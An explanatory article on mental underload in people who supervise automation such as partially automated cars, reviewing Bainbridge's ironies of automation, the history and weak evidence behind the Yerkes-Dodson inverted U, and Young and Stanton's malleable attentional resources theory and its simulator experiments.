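# Mental underload from automation and the inverted-U relation between workload and monitoring

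## Monitoring automation, mental workload and the meaning of underload

Mental underload is a state in which a task needs continuous attention but demands so little of it that performance suffers. It arises chiefly where a machine does the work and a person watches it, ready to step in if it fails. Airline pilots do this in cruise flight, as do train operators, control-room staff and, more recently, ordinary drivers. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have long worried about overload, which occurs when a task demands more than a person can give. Many of them now think underload is just as dangerous, and they often draw the relation between workload and performance as an inverted U, with performance best at a moderate workload. Poor performance is harder to explain under underload than under overload, and researchers disagree about why it happens.

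### From operating to supervising

A car that controls both its speed and its steering on a motorway is at Level 2 of the driving automation scale used by the industry. The scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat still counts as driving, even with her feet off the pedals. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that explains the scale to the public, tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features". Supervision is necessary because few Level 2 systems detect traffic lights, as SAE Update (2022) points out, and they may lose the lane on a tight curve or respond badly when another vehicle cuts in.

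When a driver steers by hand, she sees the car drift, turns the wheel, feels it resist and watches the drift stop. Each correction also gives her fresh information about the car and the road. Once she switches the automation on, the car makes the corrections. She has to keep watching the car and the road without making the corrections herself, and she also has to watch the automation. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) makes the general point that a person cannot forget a task that a machine has taken over, because it becomes an additional, obligatory monitoring task.

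Monitoring here means watching an automated system to notice and correct its failures, which are any events in which it stops working or acts wrongly. *Staying in Control* (Young, 2024) describes a simulator study with the car in this example. The vehicle in front began to slow down and the automation did not adjust the speed, so the driver had to recognise the failure, take back control and brake before the cars collided. A driver controlling the speed herself only has to see the gap closing and brake, but a supervising driver also has to realise that the car will not brake for her.

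People who control a system by hand seem to detect failures better than people who only monitor it. *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton's review of the older literature, cites a series of studies between 1969 and 1998 that found this difference. Early researchers attributed it to the feel of the controls, which may help active controllers form a better mental model of how the system behaves. Later researchers attributed it to declining vigilance, complacency or misplaced trust among the monitors. The comparison alone cannot show which explanation is right, because manual control differs from monitoring in both the feedback it gives and the demand it makes.

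### Bainbridge's irony

The classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), was published long before the public could buy self-steering cars. It deals mainly with control rooms in process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

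Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working, and the operator will not monitor it well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

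She thought it a more serious irony that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer processes more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when it differs from the computer's decision.

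Taking over from automation is no easier than monitoring it. Manual skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver supervising automation has only seconds. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, and they then need to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Bainbridge called the monitoring job "very boring but very responsible", and she knew of one plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless management was present.

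Her paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. Part of the argument does not depend on underload, since a supervisor who stayed perfectly attentive would still get out of practice. The half-hour limit may not apply directly to cars, because it concerns a source of information on which very little happens, and the view through a windscreen changes all the time even if the automation hardly ever fails. The mismatch between the job that automation leaves behind and the abilities of the person who has to do it does apply to cars.

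### Demand, capacity and workload

To say what "too little to do" means, researchers need to keep the task apart from the person. Task demand is what a task objectively requires, such as how many signals someone must handle per minute. Attentional capacity is the total amount of attention that a person can bring to bear at a given moment. Mental workload is the share of that capacity which the demand takes up, a definition that Young and Stanton trace to work by Welford in 1978. As a formula:

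mental workload = task demand ÷ attentional capacity

Nobody can measure attention in natural units, so the numbers below are invented. They give a rested driver a capacity of 100.

| Situation | Demand | Capacity | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand in light traffic | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| The same drive, but the driver is tired | 50 | 70 | 0.71 |
| The car controls speed and steering; the driver keeps a loose watch | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |
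| The same car; the driver watches both road and automation closely | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Driving by hand through a confusing junction in heavy rain | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |

A tired driver has a higher workload than a rested driver on the same road only because she has less capacity. De Waard and Rothengatter make this point in *Measuring driver behavior* to counter the common habit of equating workload with difficulty. At a confusing junction, the driver is overloaded when the ratio of demand to capacity exceeds 1, and she must drop something or make mistakes.

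Underload has no such threshold on the scale. A ratio of 0.15 is low workload, but it counts as underload only if performance suffers as a result. Because the definition includes the harm, saying that a driver missed a failure because she was underloaded explains nothing until one can say how the low workload caused her to miss it.

On the simplest view of attention, underload should do no damage. Young describes the traditional picture of capacity as a bucket of fixed volume. Task demands fill it, and performance drops once it overflows. Suppose a driver with 100 units of attention is keeping a loose watch on the automation when the car in front brakes and the automation does nothing. If dealing with the emergency takes 70 units, she ought to cope, because her bucket was nearly empty. If real drivers in her position do not cope, then either the capacity was not there when they needed it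 or they were using it for something other than the road.

Automation does not always lower workload, as the fourth row of the table shows. *Automation and mental workload*, which Young wrote for the European Union's railway agency (ERA), describes a hypothetical conscientious car owner using a new autopilot for the first time. He must keep his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road or an alarm will sound, while also trying to work out what the system is doing from a display that offers little more than a small icon. He finds this harder than driving the car himself. Young claims more generally that automation can raise and lower workload within the same job, as when pilots have too little to do in cruise flight and too much at take-off and landing.

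Research on real and simulated cars is similarly divided. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* notes that many studies, using eye trackers, secondary tasks and physiological measures, report lower mental demand in automated driving. But *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi, who found that workload was not significantly lower in Level 2 driving than in manual driving. They suggest that the reduction may appear only in drivers who have experience with the automation, or late in a long drive.

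Interviews with Tesla owners fit that suggestion fairly well. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, users reported less mental work with Autopilot, the car's established motorway system, but more with FSD Beta. FSD Beta was unfinished, and they had to be ready for it to do the wrong thing at the worst time. The users were enthusiasts describing their own experience, so the interviews are weak evidence of how large these changes in workload are. Still, an experimenter has to measure workload and cannot assume that switching on the automation has reduced it.

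### What underload is not

Young complains that people often misunderstand mental underload, and he distinguishes it from four related concepts. The easiest to distinguish is inactivity. A passenger asleep in the back seat has no task and no events to watch for. A driver supervising the automation faces very low demand, but it never reaches zero, and she has to stay engaged throughout.

Boredom is a feeling of weariness that comes from a lack of engagement. Underload concerns the relation between demand and performance, so in principle a driver could be bored and still catch every failure, or be content and miss one. In practice the two are harder to separate. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one family of theories in which monotony produces boredom, and boredom leads people to withdraw gradually from the task. If these theories are right, boredom is one of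 the steps by which low demand harms performance, and removing the boredom might also remove the harm.

Skilled automatic action also takes little mental effort. Someone who has driven the same route for years barely thinks about it but can still respond quickly when a child runs out, whereas an underloaded person tends to lose that ability. In Young's simulator study, skilled drivers coped better with the failure than less experienced ones, although the automation had put both groups into underload. He attributes this to the skilled drivers' unconscious habit of braking, developed over years of driving. Automatic skill can therefore protect a person from the effects of underload.

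In January 2018, a London Underground train left Notting Hill Gate station with a passenger trapped in its doors and dragged her along the platform and about 15 metres into the tunnel. The train drove automatically between stations, and the operator worked the doors and checked the platform. In his article for the railway agency, Young explains that low workload and repetitive actions can lead an operator to respond automatically. This reduces attention, so the operator performs the routine smoothly but misses the one occasion that differs. In this case, the lapse occurred during a task that the operator performed himself.

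Complacency is the hardest of the four to distinguish from the others. It means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Young links it to over-trust and calls it a natural response to highly reliable systems. A driver who distrusts her car and always watches the road is not complacent, but she may still react late if hours of underload have dulled her attention. Complacency can also occur without underload, since a driver busy with a phone call and a difficult route may well check the automated steering too rarely. Most real cases lie somewhere between these two, because high reliability both encourages people to check less and keeps their workload low by seldom requiring them to intervene. A missed failure looks the same to an observer whichever condition caused it.

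### Too little to do, or too much

Evidence is mixed on whether low workload makes people worse at handling automation failures. Young and Stanton cite a handful of driving-simulator studies in which people dealt with failures of the automation less well than people who had been driving by hand. The poorer performance generally went with lower workload, suggesting that having too little to do is harmful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found signs of the opposite in a flight simulation. When people also had manual tasks, those whose automation kept a constant reliability were, after about 20 minutes, substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.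 If low demand were harmful in itself, they should have done badly. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load.

Researchers have offered five explanations of how demand affects monitoring. According to the oldest, people perform best at a middle level of arousal, which ranges from drowsy to agitated, and a supervisor with little to do sinks below that level. In Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory, attentional capacity itself shrinks when demand falls. According to mind-wandering accounts, the capacity remains but the supervisor's attention drifts from the monotonous task to unrelated thoughts. Other researchers argue that watching for rare events is hard work, not an easy task, and that people cannot keep it up for long. The fifth explanation is that competing tasks draw attention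 away from a machine that seems to be working without help.

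## The view that performance peaks at a middle level of arousal

Arousal is the general level of physiological and mental activation. On the arousal account, a supervisor misses failures because her arousal is too low. Automation removes much of the stimulation that a driver gets from steering by hand, so her arousal falls, and she may react slowly to brake lights even when she is looking straight at them. Too much arousal also hurts performance, since a panicking driver may freeze or do something useless. Performance should therefore be best at some level in between.

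Textbooks usually credit this view to a 1908 experiment on mice, but the results only weakly support it. A better argument came from brain physiology in the 1950s.

### Why low stimulation might dull a monitor

Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, started from the then-recent discovery that signals from the senses reach the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, by two routes. The direct route is fast and carries information about the outside world. The other passes through a network of fibres in the brain stem, which mixes the signals so thoroughly that they no longer carry any message. These signals still stimulate the cortex, which needs this background support before it can use the information from the direct route. Hebb called the effect of the direct route the cue function and the effect of the other the arousal function. He argued that without arousal,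 a signal from the eye reaches the visual part of the cortex and goes no further.

This would explain how a person can look at a warning and not respond to it. The brake lights provide the cue, but if little else has happened for an hour, the driver's arousal may be too low for the cue to affect what she does. More stimulation would help her, but only up to a point. Hebb suggested that too much bombardment from the brain stem interferes with the delicate adjustments that behaviour depends on, perhaps by setting off irrelevant responses. He mentioned two people in Montreal who were suddenly in extreme danger and had time to escape, but did not move.

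Hebb's evidence that performance suffers at low arousal came from an experiment by Bexton, Heron and Scott. They paid students 20 dollars a day, far more than the students could earn elsewhere, to do nothing, see nothing and hear or touch very little. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then craved stimulation of almost any kind. Some asked repeatedly for a recording of an old stock-market report. After four or five hours, they said they could not follow a connected train of thought. Their performance on problem-solving and intelligence tests also declined, although the experimenters saw no serious emotional change. Hebb had believed that a well-nourished brain keeps itself active, but this result changed his mind.

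The experiment is good evidence that a severe lack of stimulation can impair the thinking of healthy, well-paid volunteers. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because the students were not watching for anything and Hebb reported their mood and test performance, not their arousal. The students could also think coherently for the first four or five hours, whereas Bainbridge took Mackworth's studies to show that visual attention fails after about half an hour. A person watching a dial has more to look at than a person in isolation, so it is odd that her arousal should fall so much faster.

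Arousal theorists might answer that repetition is itself sedating. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, describe theories in which a tediously repetitive task inhibits the brain-stem activation that people need to pick out a signal. They also raise the objection that people consistently describe long watches as effortful, tiring and stressful, and it isn't obvious why drifting towards sleep should feel like hard work.

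### The experiment with the mice

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, studied how the strength of an electric shock affects the speed of learning. Each of their 40 mice had to choose the white passage over the black one, and the experimenter shocked it if it started into the black passage. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it made no errors for three consecutive days. Its score was the number of trials before those three days.

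In the experimenters' first set of trials, only one of four mice given a weak shock had learned the habit after 20 days. Mice given a medium shock learned it after an average of 80 trials. Mice given a strong shock learned more slowly than those given the medium shock, although the experimenters had expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until they caused injury.

To save time, Yerkes and Dodson then made the passages much easier to tell apart by increasing the difference in brightness. The strongest shock now gave the fastest learning, which contradicted the first result. They suspected that the difficulty of the task was responsible. When they tested this by making the passages hard to tell apart, a fairly weak shock gave the fastest learning.

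| Telling the passages apart | Shock strengths tried (in the experimenters' units) | Mice at each strength | Strength with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Five, from 135 to 420 | 4 | 420 |
| Medium | Three: about 125, 300 and 500 | 4 | 300 |
| Hard | Four | 2 | 195 |

Yerkes and Dodson concluded that the best shock is weaker when the discrimination is harder. Performance on the easy task never declined as the shock grew stronger, so it did not follow the familiar single hump. They admitted that they had not found the point at which learning would slow, because they did not want to injure the animals. The strongest shock on the easy task was also weaker than the strongest on the medium task, so these data can't rule out that mice on the easy task would have slowed down at 500 units too.

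The experimenters blamed an irregularity in the results for the easy task on having only four mice at each strength, and then used only two at each strength for the hard task. Teigen (2017) reports in *En artikkel for alle årstider*, a Norwegian article on the history of the law, that Bäumler re-analysed the original data in 1994 and found doubtful support for the claimed results.

Even a flawless version of the experiment would differ greatly from supervising a machine. It measured how quickly mice learned under punishments of different strengths. Nobody measured arousal, a concept that Teigen points out psychologists did not yet have, and the mice were not waiting for a rare event.

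### How a result about learning became a law of performance

According to Teigen, early citations treated the result as support for an optimal level of punishment, drive or motivation. It became famous in the 1950s, when inverted-U curves came into fashion. Hebb drew one for arousal without citing the mouse experiments. Hans Eysenck, at the Maudsley hospital in London, did invoke them. He believed that neurotic and introverted people are easily overstimulated, while stable and outgoing people benefit from a challenge. Broadhurst, who worked on rats at the same hospital, called for a revival of the law.

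Later writers took arousal from Hebb, credited the result to Yerkes and Dodson, and reduced three curves with different peaks to one. Teigen found that authors had variously put stimulus strength, punishment, motivation, drive, emotionality, arousal, stress and anxiety on the horizontal axis, and learning, performance, coping, problem solving and memory on the vertical axis. The diagram's simplicity may have helped it spread. Corbett considers this possibility in *From law to folklore* (2015) and finds the evidence for the law inadequate.

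Teigen first told this history in 1994, in an article with the ironic title "Yerkes-Dodson: A law for all seasons". When he checked the citations to it, he found that most were wrong even by a lenient standard. Many authors cited his criticism as proof of an optimal level of arousal. The article was also wrongly cited as discussing "how much workload is too much".

A curve can be right even if people cite the wrong experiment for it, and Teigen allows that some of these curves may be based on good research. The review *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* concedes that the original groups were unacceptably small, but lists later replications in cats, rats and people. If these hold up, they support the original claim that the best level depends on the task's difficulty.

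The Yerkes-Dodson law holds that harder discriminations go best at lower levels of arousal, so anyone using it to explain underload must first decide how hard it is to spot an automation failure. If spotting a subtle failure is a hard discrimination, a rather drowsy supervisor might be close to her best level of arousal, but if it is an easy one, she needs to be more aroused.

### From arousal to workload

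In discussions of automation, the inverted U usually has workload on its horizontal axis. The reasoning seems to be that demanding tasks provide stimulation and stimulation raises arousal, so performance should follow the same curve whichever of these is plotted. But demand is a property of the task, arousal is a state of the person, and workload depends on both the task and the person.

Workload and arousal can move in opposite directions. The tired driver in the earlier table has a higher workload than the rested driver on the same road, but lower arousal because she is drowsy. If she drives badly, one person can blame too much workload and another too little arousal, and both explanations fit an inverted U. Similarly, a supervisor who is worried about losing her job may be highly aroused while the automation leaves her with almost nothing to do.

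De Waard (1996), in *The measurement of drivers' mental workload*, drew workload and performance as separate curves over task demand, which he divided into six regions. In the lowest, deactivation, demand is so low that the driver's state deteriorates and her performance with it. In the second, she performs well, but only by making an effort to stay in a fit state to do the task. In the third, where demand is moderate, she copes easily and performs well. In the fourth, she still performs well, but only by putting effort into the task itself. In the fifth, effort no longer suffices and her performance declines. In the sixth, she is overloaded and her performance is at its lowest.

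In this scheme, performance stays high over a broad middle range, while workload is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends. Arousal theorists can therefore answer the objection that monitoring feels like hard work by saying that the supervisor on an empty motorway is working to stay awake. The scheme also implies that a driver may hold her lane perfectly for an hour while putting more and more effort into staying alert, and an experimenter who records only her steering will miss the problem.

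### A plateau in place of a peak

Hancock and Warm (1989), in *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention*, went further and treated the task itself as the main source of stress. Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, describe most fully how the model works. Its horizontal axis runs from hypostress (too little stimulation or demand) to hyperstress (too much). Over a wide range in between, people adapt successfully and performance stays level.

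The model has nested zones. In the innermost zone, small changes in demand require no adjustment. In the next zone, people have to put in effort but remain comfortable. If demand becomes more extreme, they begin to feel stressed but still perform well. Performance fails only after that, and the body's regulation fails last, for example when someone loses consciousness. The order is supposed to be the same whether demand rises or falls, so a supervisor whose work keeps dwindling should first feel strained and only later start to miss failures.

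Hancock and Warm also suggested that the transitions may be abrupt, whereas Hockey, another stress theorist, expected performance to decline gradually. This matters for monitoring because a supervisor's performance will give little warning of an abrupt failure.

Because performance is level across the middle, giving slightly more work to someone already on the plateau should not change how many failures she catches. On the single-peaked curve, any move towards the peak should help her catch more.

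Researchers disagree about how far this model departs from the older law. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, call it an extension of the inverted U. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, propose it as a replacement for a law they consider fundamentally flawed. They think the idea of a single level of arousal has failed, and they make attention and adaptability central instead. If they are right, evidence of poor performance at both extremes would support their model without showing that arousal is the cause.

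### A test that found no dip at the low end

Szalma and Teo tested the model on 318 psychology students. The students watched two-digit numbers appear on a screen and pressed the space bar whenever the two digits were the same or differed by one, as in 99 or 54. Each student monitored one, two, four and eight positions on the screen in separate 12-minute sessions. The numbers appeared 8, 12, 16 or 20 times per minute, depending on the group.

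Detection was best where demand was lowest. Students caught 95 per cent of the signals with one position and eight events per minute, but only 28 per cent with eight positions and 20 events per minute. In the sessions with more than one position, accuracy was fairly stable at the slower rates and fell at the faster ones, much as one would expect if performance holds steady over a range of demand and drops above it. There was no sign that performance also dropped when demand was low.

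Students in the easiest condition seem to have been less engaged and a little slower, but they still noticed nearly every signal. Their average engagement, rated on a questionnaire covering energy, motivation and concentration, fell from 13.4 before the task to 9.3 after it, the lowest figure in the study. They took 1.14 seconds to respond to a signal, compared with 0.95 seconds for students who watched one position at the fastest rate. Their ratings of workload and distress were also the lowest in the study, which does not fit the idea that people feel strained when demand gets too low.

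These data do show an inverted U if one scores the students differently. Szalma and Teo divided the number of correct detections by the total time spent responding. This measure of throughput was highest at about 16 events per minute and lower on either side, whereas the number of correct detections fell steadily as the event rate rose. For a supervisor who has to notice a single failure, the number of detections is the more relevant measure, although a slow response can also cause a crash.

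The study does not show that underload is harmless. Ten signals appeared in every three minutes, and no session was longer than 12 minutes, whereas a driver supervising a good system may wait weeks between failures. The study provides much evidence about the effects of excessive demand but very little about the kind of demand that worries automation researchers. Szalma and Teo noted that direct evidence of harm from low demand was lacking for cognitively complex tasks.

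### Whether any result could count against the curve

Any outcome fits the inverted U if nobody has said where the peak is. Teigen quotes Hancock's remark that the curve "never saw a data set it could not explain". Suppose automation lowers a driver's workload. If she then misses more failures, a defender of the inverted U can place both workload levels on the rising side of the curve. If she catches more, the defender can place both on the falling side. If she catches as many as before, the defender can place them at equal heights on opposite sides of the peak.

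The conflicting results on automation show how easily this happens. The inverted U explains them only if there is some reason, apart from the results, to think that the people who did well when they only monitored were near the middle. Without such a reason, putting Young and Stanton's underloaded simulator drivers on the left of the peak and the busy monitors of Parasuraman and colleagues on the right only seems to resolve the conflict.

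The arousal account could be tested more strictly. An experimenter could measure arousal separately from performance, at three or more levels, and predict where performance will peak before looking at the detection rates. A better test would change arousal without changing the task, for example with caffeine. If low arousal makes drowsy monitors miss signals, caffeine should help them, and the same dose should harm the performance of people who are already agitated. Hancock and Warm's model can be tested differently. In their model, comfort declines before performance does, so a supervisor who felt perfectly comfortable while missing failure after failure would be evidence against it.

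Physiology offers the most promising answer to the objection that the curve can fit any result, because it can define arousal independently of performance. Dehais and colleagues review work on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which helps people select actions and monitor what they are doing. Its neurons respond to two chemicals, noradrenaline and dopamine, in an inverted U, firing less when there is too little or too much of either. They suggest that this may be why people lose control of their attention during long, unrewarding periods of passive supervision.

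This mechanism is more specific than Hebb's, and it makes a mid-level peak in human performance more plausible. It does not establish such a peak for monitoring, because neurons could fire most at a middle level of these chemicals without people detecting the most failures at that level. It also remains to be shown that supervising a reliable machine lowers these chemicals enough to matter.

Brain chemistry is also evidence against a single scale of arousal. Noradrenaline is associated with arousal, while dopamine is involved in how the brain processes the rewards of a task. Dehais and colleagues therefore treat arousal (physiological readiness to respond) and engagement (the effort a person invests in the task) as separate dimensions. A driver could be wide awake but put no effort into watching the automation, and loud music or coffee might then do little to help. Young and Stanton claim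 that their theory of shrinking capacity does not depend on arousal.

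## The view that attentional capacity shrinks when demand falls

If Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory (MART) is right, a driver who has been supervising her car's automation may have too little attention to cope when it fails, even if she is wide awake and trying hard.

The main evidence comes from a driving simulator experiment. As the car took over more of the driving, drivers did a second task less efficiently, at least by one measure. But that measure depends on where drivers looked, and it could fall even if their attentional capacity did not shrink.

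### One pool of attention or several

In 1973, Kahneman proposed that attention is a single limited pool. On this view, a person can do two tasks at once as long as the tasks' combined demands do not exceed its capacity. Kahneman and others held that this capacity could vary with age, mood and arousal.

Wickens later described experiments in which people did two tasks together perfectly well even when one became harder. If both tasks drew on a single pool of attention, performance on at least one should eventually have suffered. He proposed instead that seeing and hearing draw on separate pools, as do verbal and spatial thinking. In his account, working out what is going on also uses a different pool from choosing and making a response. This would explain why, while driving, it is easier to follow spoken directions than to read a map.

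Researchers who applied these models usually assumed that the pools stay the same size when the task changes. Age changes slowly, and they treated mood and arousal as stable during an experiment. Young and Stanton instead proposed that the relevant pool shrinks within a short time if a task makes little use of it. If only the pool for seeing and spatial thinking shrinks, a supervisor should still respond normally to speech, which would be easy to test.

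### How a smaller capacity would cause harm

The theory matters most when demand rises suddenly. Write C(D) for the capacity a person has while she is dealing with demand D, and suppose that it rises with D up to some maximum. An emergency that demands E units of attention will be too much for her if E is larger than C(D). Underload is to blame if she could have coped at her maximum capacity, that is, if

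C(D) < E ≤ maximum capacity

On this view, the driver in the earlier example, who had 100 units of attention, might have only 60 when demand falls. These numbers are invented.

| Before the emergency | Demand before | Capacity | Demand of the emergency | Workload in the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 50 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Supervising, if capacity is fixed | 15 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
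| Supervising, if capacity shrinks | 15 | 60 | 70 | 1.17 |

If capacity shrinks, the emergency demands more attention than the supervising driver has. Young and Birrell point out in *Task pre-loading* that she could ordinarily have managed it. Both drivers could handle an emergency that demanded only 50 units, and neither could handle one that demanded 110. The theory therefore predicts a difference between them only for emergencies of moderate difficulty, and an experimenter who stages a failure that is too easy or too hard will not find it.

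The prediction also requires capacity to recover slowly. If it returned to 100 as soon as the brake lights came on, the earlier shrinkage would do no harm. If it grew back by two units a second, the driver would take five seconds to reach the 70 units she needs, and a car on a motorway travels about 150 metres in that time.

For automation to lower workload, capacity must also shrink proportionally less than demand. Workload is demand divided by capacity, so if demand fell from 50 to 15 and capacity fell in the same proportion, from 100 to 30, workload would stay at 0.50.

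Young and Stanton use the theory to explain why performance might follow an inverted U. They claim that attention limits performance at almost every level of demand. People have less capacity when demand is low and not enough when it is very high, so they should perform best in between. If capacity is fixed, by contrast, someone with attention to spare cannot improve by paying more attention, because only the quality of her information (a foggy view of the road, for example) limits her performance.

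The supervising driver in the last row has 60 units of attention and needs only 15 for her current task, so it is unclear from this argument why she would do that task any worse than before. MART gives a good reason why she might botch a sudden takeover, but a weaker one why she would fail to notice the brake lights in the first place, unless noticing them takes a lot of attention.

### Whether the theory needs arousal or effort

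The idea grew out of research on arousal. Some psychologists explain the arousal curve by proposing that as arousal rises, people have more attentional resources but less working memory, which holds the information they are currently using. They need both, so they perform best at a middle level of arousal. Young and Stanton suggested that workload might affect attentional resources in the same way.

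In a strong version of the theory, attentional capacity follows workload up to a limit and does not depend on arousal or effort. Its proponents separate workload from arousal because the two are imperfectly linked. For instance, muscle movements and the body's daily rhythm can change a physiological reading while workload stays the same.

Other researchers had already tried to explain underload in terms of effort. According to the "par hypothesis", operators have a personal standard for a task and adjust their effort to maintain it as demand changes. Desmond and Hoyes concluded in 1996 that people may perform badly at low demand because they fail to raise their effort to match the task. Young and Stanton think their own theory is simpler because it doesn't rely on effort or motivation.

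On a weaker version, people have less attention available after a spell of low demand, but this may be because their arousal has dropped or they have stopped trying. This is easier to believe, and Kahneman's model already allows for it, since the size of his attentional pool can change with arousal. But the weaker version hardly competes with the arousal account, because it makes shrinking capacity one of the ways low arousal does harm. The two versions also predict different effects of coffee on a driver who still has little to do: it should restore her capacity if low arousal has shrunk it, but make no difference if the strong version is right.

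### The 2002 experiment

*Malleable attentional resources theory* (Young and Stanton, 2002) reported the first test. Thirty drivers used a simulator in ten-minute trials with four levels of automation: none, cruise control, automatic steering, and both systems together. When the driving left them time, they also did a second task, in which they mentally rotated figures and pressed a button to show whether the figures were the same or different. Because drivers set their own pace on this task, the number they got right is a rough measure of how much attention the driving left over. Young explains that the task competes with driving for the same visual and spatial resources.

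| Automation | Mean correct responses | Change from driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108.5 | |
| Cruise control | 111.3 | 3 per cent more |
| Automatic steering | 181.8 | 68 per cent more |
| Both | 214.3 | 98 per cent more |

Cruise control barely changed how many correct answers drivers gave, but automatic steering increased the number substantially. With both systems on, they gave nearly twice as many as when they drove by hand. This suggests that automatic steering greatly reduced their workload.

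These scores cannot show whether capacity changed as well, because a driver with a fixed capacity would also do more of the second task if the driving took less of her attention. So Young and Stanton also recorded eye movements and calculated what they called the attention ratio:

attention ratio = correct responses on the second task ÷ time spent looking at it

For 20 of the drivers, Young and Stanton divided the number of correct answers on the second task by the number of seconds spent looking at it. When workload was lower, drivers got more answers right in total but fewer per second of looking. If the 20 were typical of the 30, they must have at least roughly doubled the time they spent looking at the second task when both systems were on. Young and Stanton inferred that drivers got fewer answers right per second because they had less attention available.

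In *The psychology of driving automation*, Stanton, Young and Walker go further and say that automation is unlikely to leave the driver any spare capacity, because attentional resources are inextricably linked to task demand. The 2002 scores make this hard to accept. Drivers may have had less attention at each moment, but over ten minutes they had enough to spare to do nearly twice as much of another task.

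### Other reasons for the ratio to fall

The attention ratio measures capacity only if drivers think about the figures exactly when they are looking at them. But a driver who is steering by hand has to keep looking back at the road, and she may finish rotating a figure in her head after her eyes have left it. The ratio then includes her answer but not all the time she spent on it. A driver with both systems on has less reason to look away, so she may keep her eyes on the figures until she has answered. She may also look at them when she isn't thinking about them.

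Suppose, for illustration, that every driver needs two seconds of thought per answer.

| Driver | Looking time per answer | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Steers by hand, and finishes the last half second of thought while looking at the road | 1.5 seconds | 0.67 |
| Has both systems on, and looks until she answers | 2 seconds | 0.50 |
| Has both systems on, and lets her gaze rest for another half second | 2.5 seconds | 0.40 |

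The ratio falls by 40 per cent from the first row to the last, although all three drivers think equally fast. A difference in effort could also lower the ratio, because a driver who must soon look back at the road has a reason to hurry through the self-paced task, while one with plenty of time can work slowly.

Young and Stanton reply that drivers made errors at a steady rate of about 5 per cent. This counts against the idea that drivers with time to spare slowed down to be more accurate, and makes it unlikely that they had become careless. But someone who finishes a rotation while looking at the road need not make more errors than someone who finishes it while looking at the figure, and a person who works at a leisurely pace may make very few. Extra time can also improve accuracy only a little when people are already right about 95 per cent of the time. The steady error rate therefore doesn't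 rule out either of the explanations based on where drivers looked.

Young and Stanton also cite several other studies in which performance and workload rose together, as one would expect if more demanding work increased capacity. They add a finding from memory research that memory span correlated positively with performance on a simultaneous reasoning task. The memory researchers had explained this by the demands of correcting errors, and Young and Stanton say only that their theory is also consistent with it. They considered the attention-ratio result sufficient to justify more research on the theory.

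The experiment gives no direct evidence that reduced capacity does harm. Young and Stanton staged no failure, and driving did not get worse. The lack of decline is unsurprising, because when the machine is steering, a measure such as lane position mostly reflects how well it steers. Still, the result does not support their claim that attention limits performance even when demand is low.

A stricter version of the experiment would show each pair of figures for the same short time at every level of automation. The experimenter could then compare how quickly and accurately drivers answered. If capacity had shrunk, drivers should do worse with both systems on, though they might also do worse because they were trying less hard.

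The theory also implies that second tasks can mismeasure workload. Researchers often assume that the demands of the main task and the attention left over add up to a constant. The supervising driver whose capacity has shrunk to 60 units, for example, uses 15 on her main task and has 45 left for the second. A researcher who assumes that she has 100 would conclude that supervising takes 55 units, more than the 50 that driving by hand takes.

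Young and Stanton accept that such comparisons can no longer give absolute amounts, but they think a higher score on the second task would still indicate an easier main task. Even that may not hold, since in the example driving by hand leaves 50 units and supervising, which is easier, leaves only 45. Scores rose with automation in the 2002 experiment, so either capacity shrank less than in the example or driving by hand took up more than half of the drivers' attention.

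### Drivers of different skill

Young and Stanton then asked whether the pattern held for people who find driving harder. *What's skill got to do with it?*, a chapter of their 2023 book on driving automation, describes an extension of the 2002 experiment with four levels of driver skill and four levels of automation. Skill had little effect on the workload drivers reported, but the effect of automation on the second task depended on the driver's skill. With few exceptions, the capacity that Young and Stanton inferred from eye movements rose and fell with workload at every skill level.

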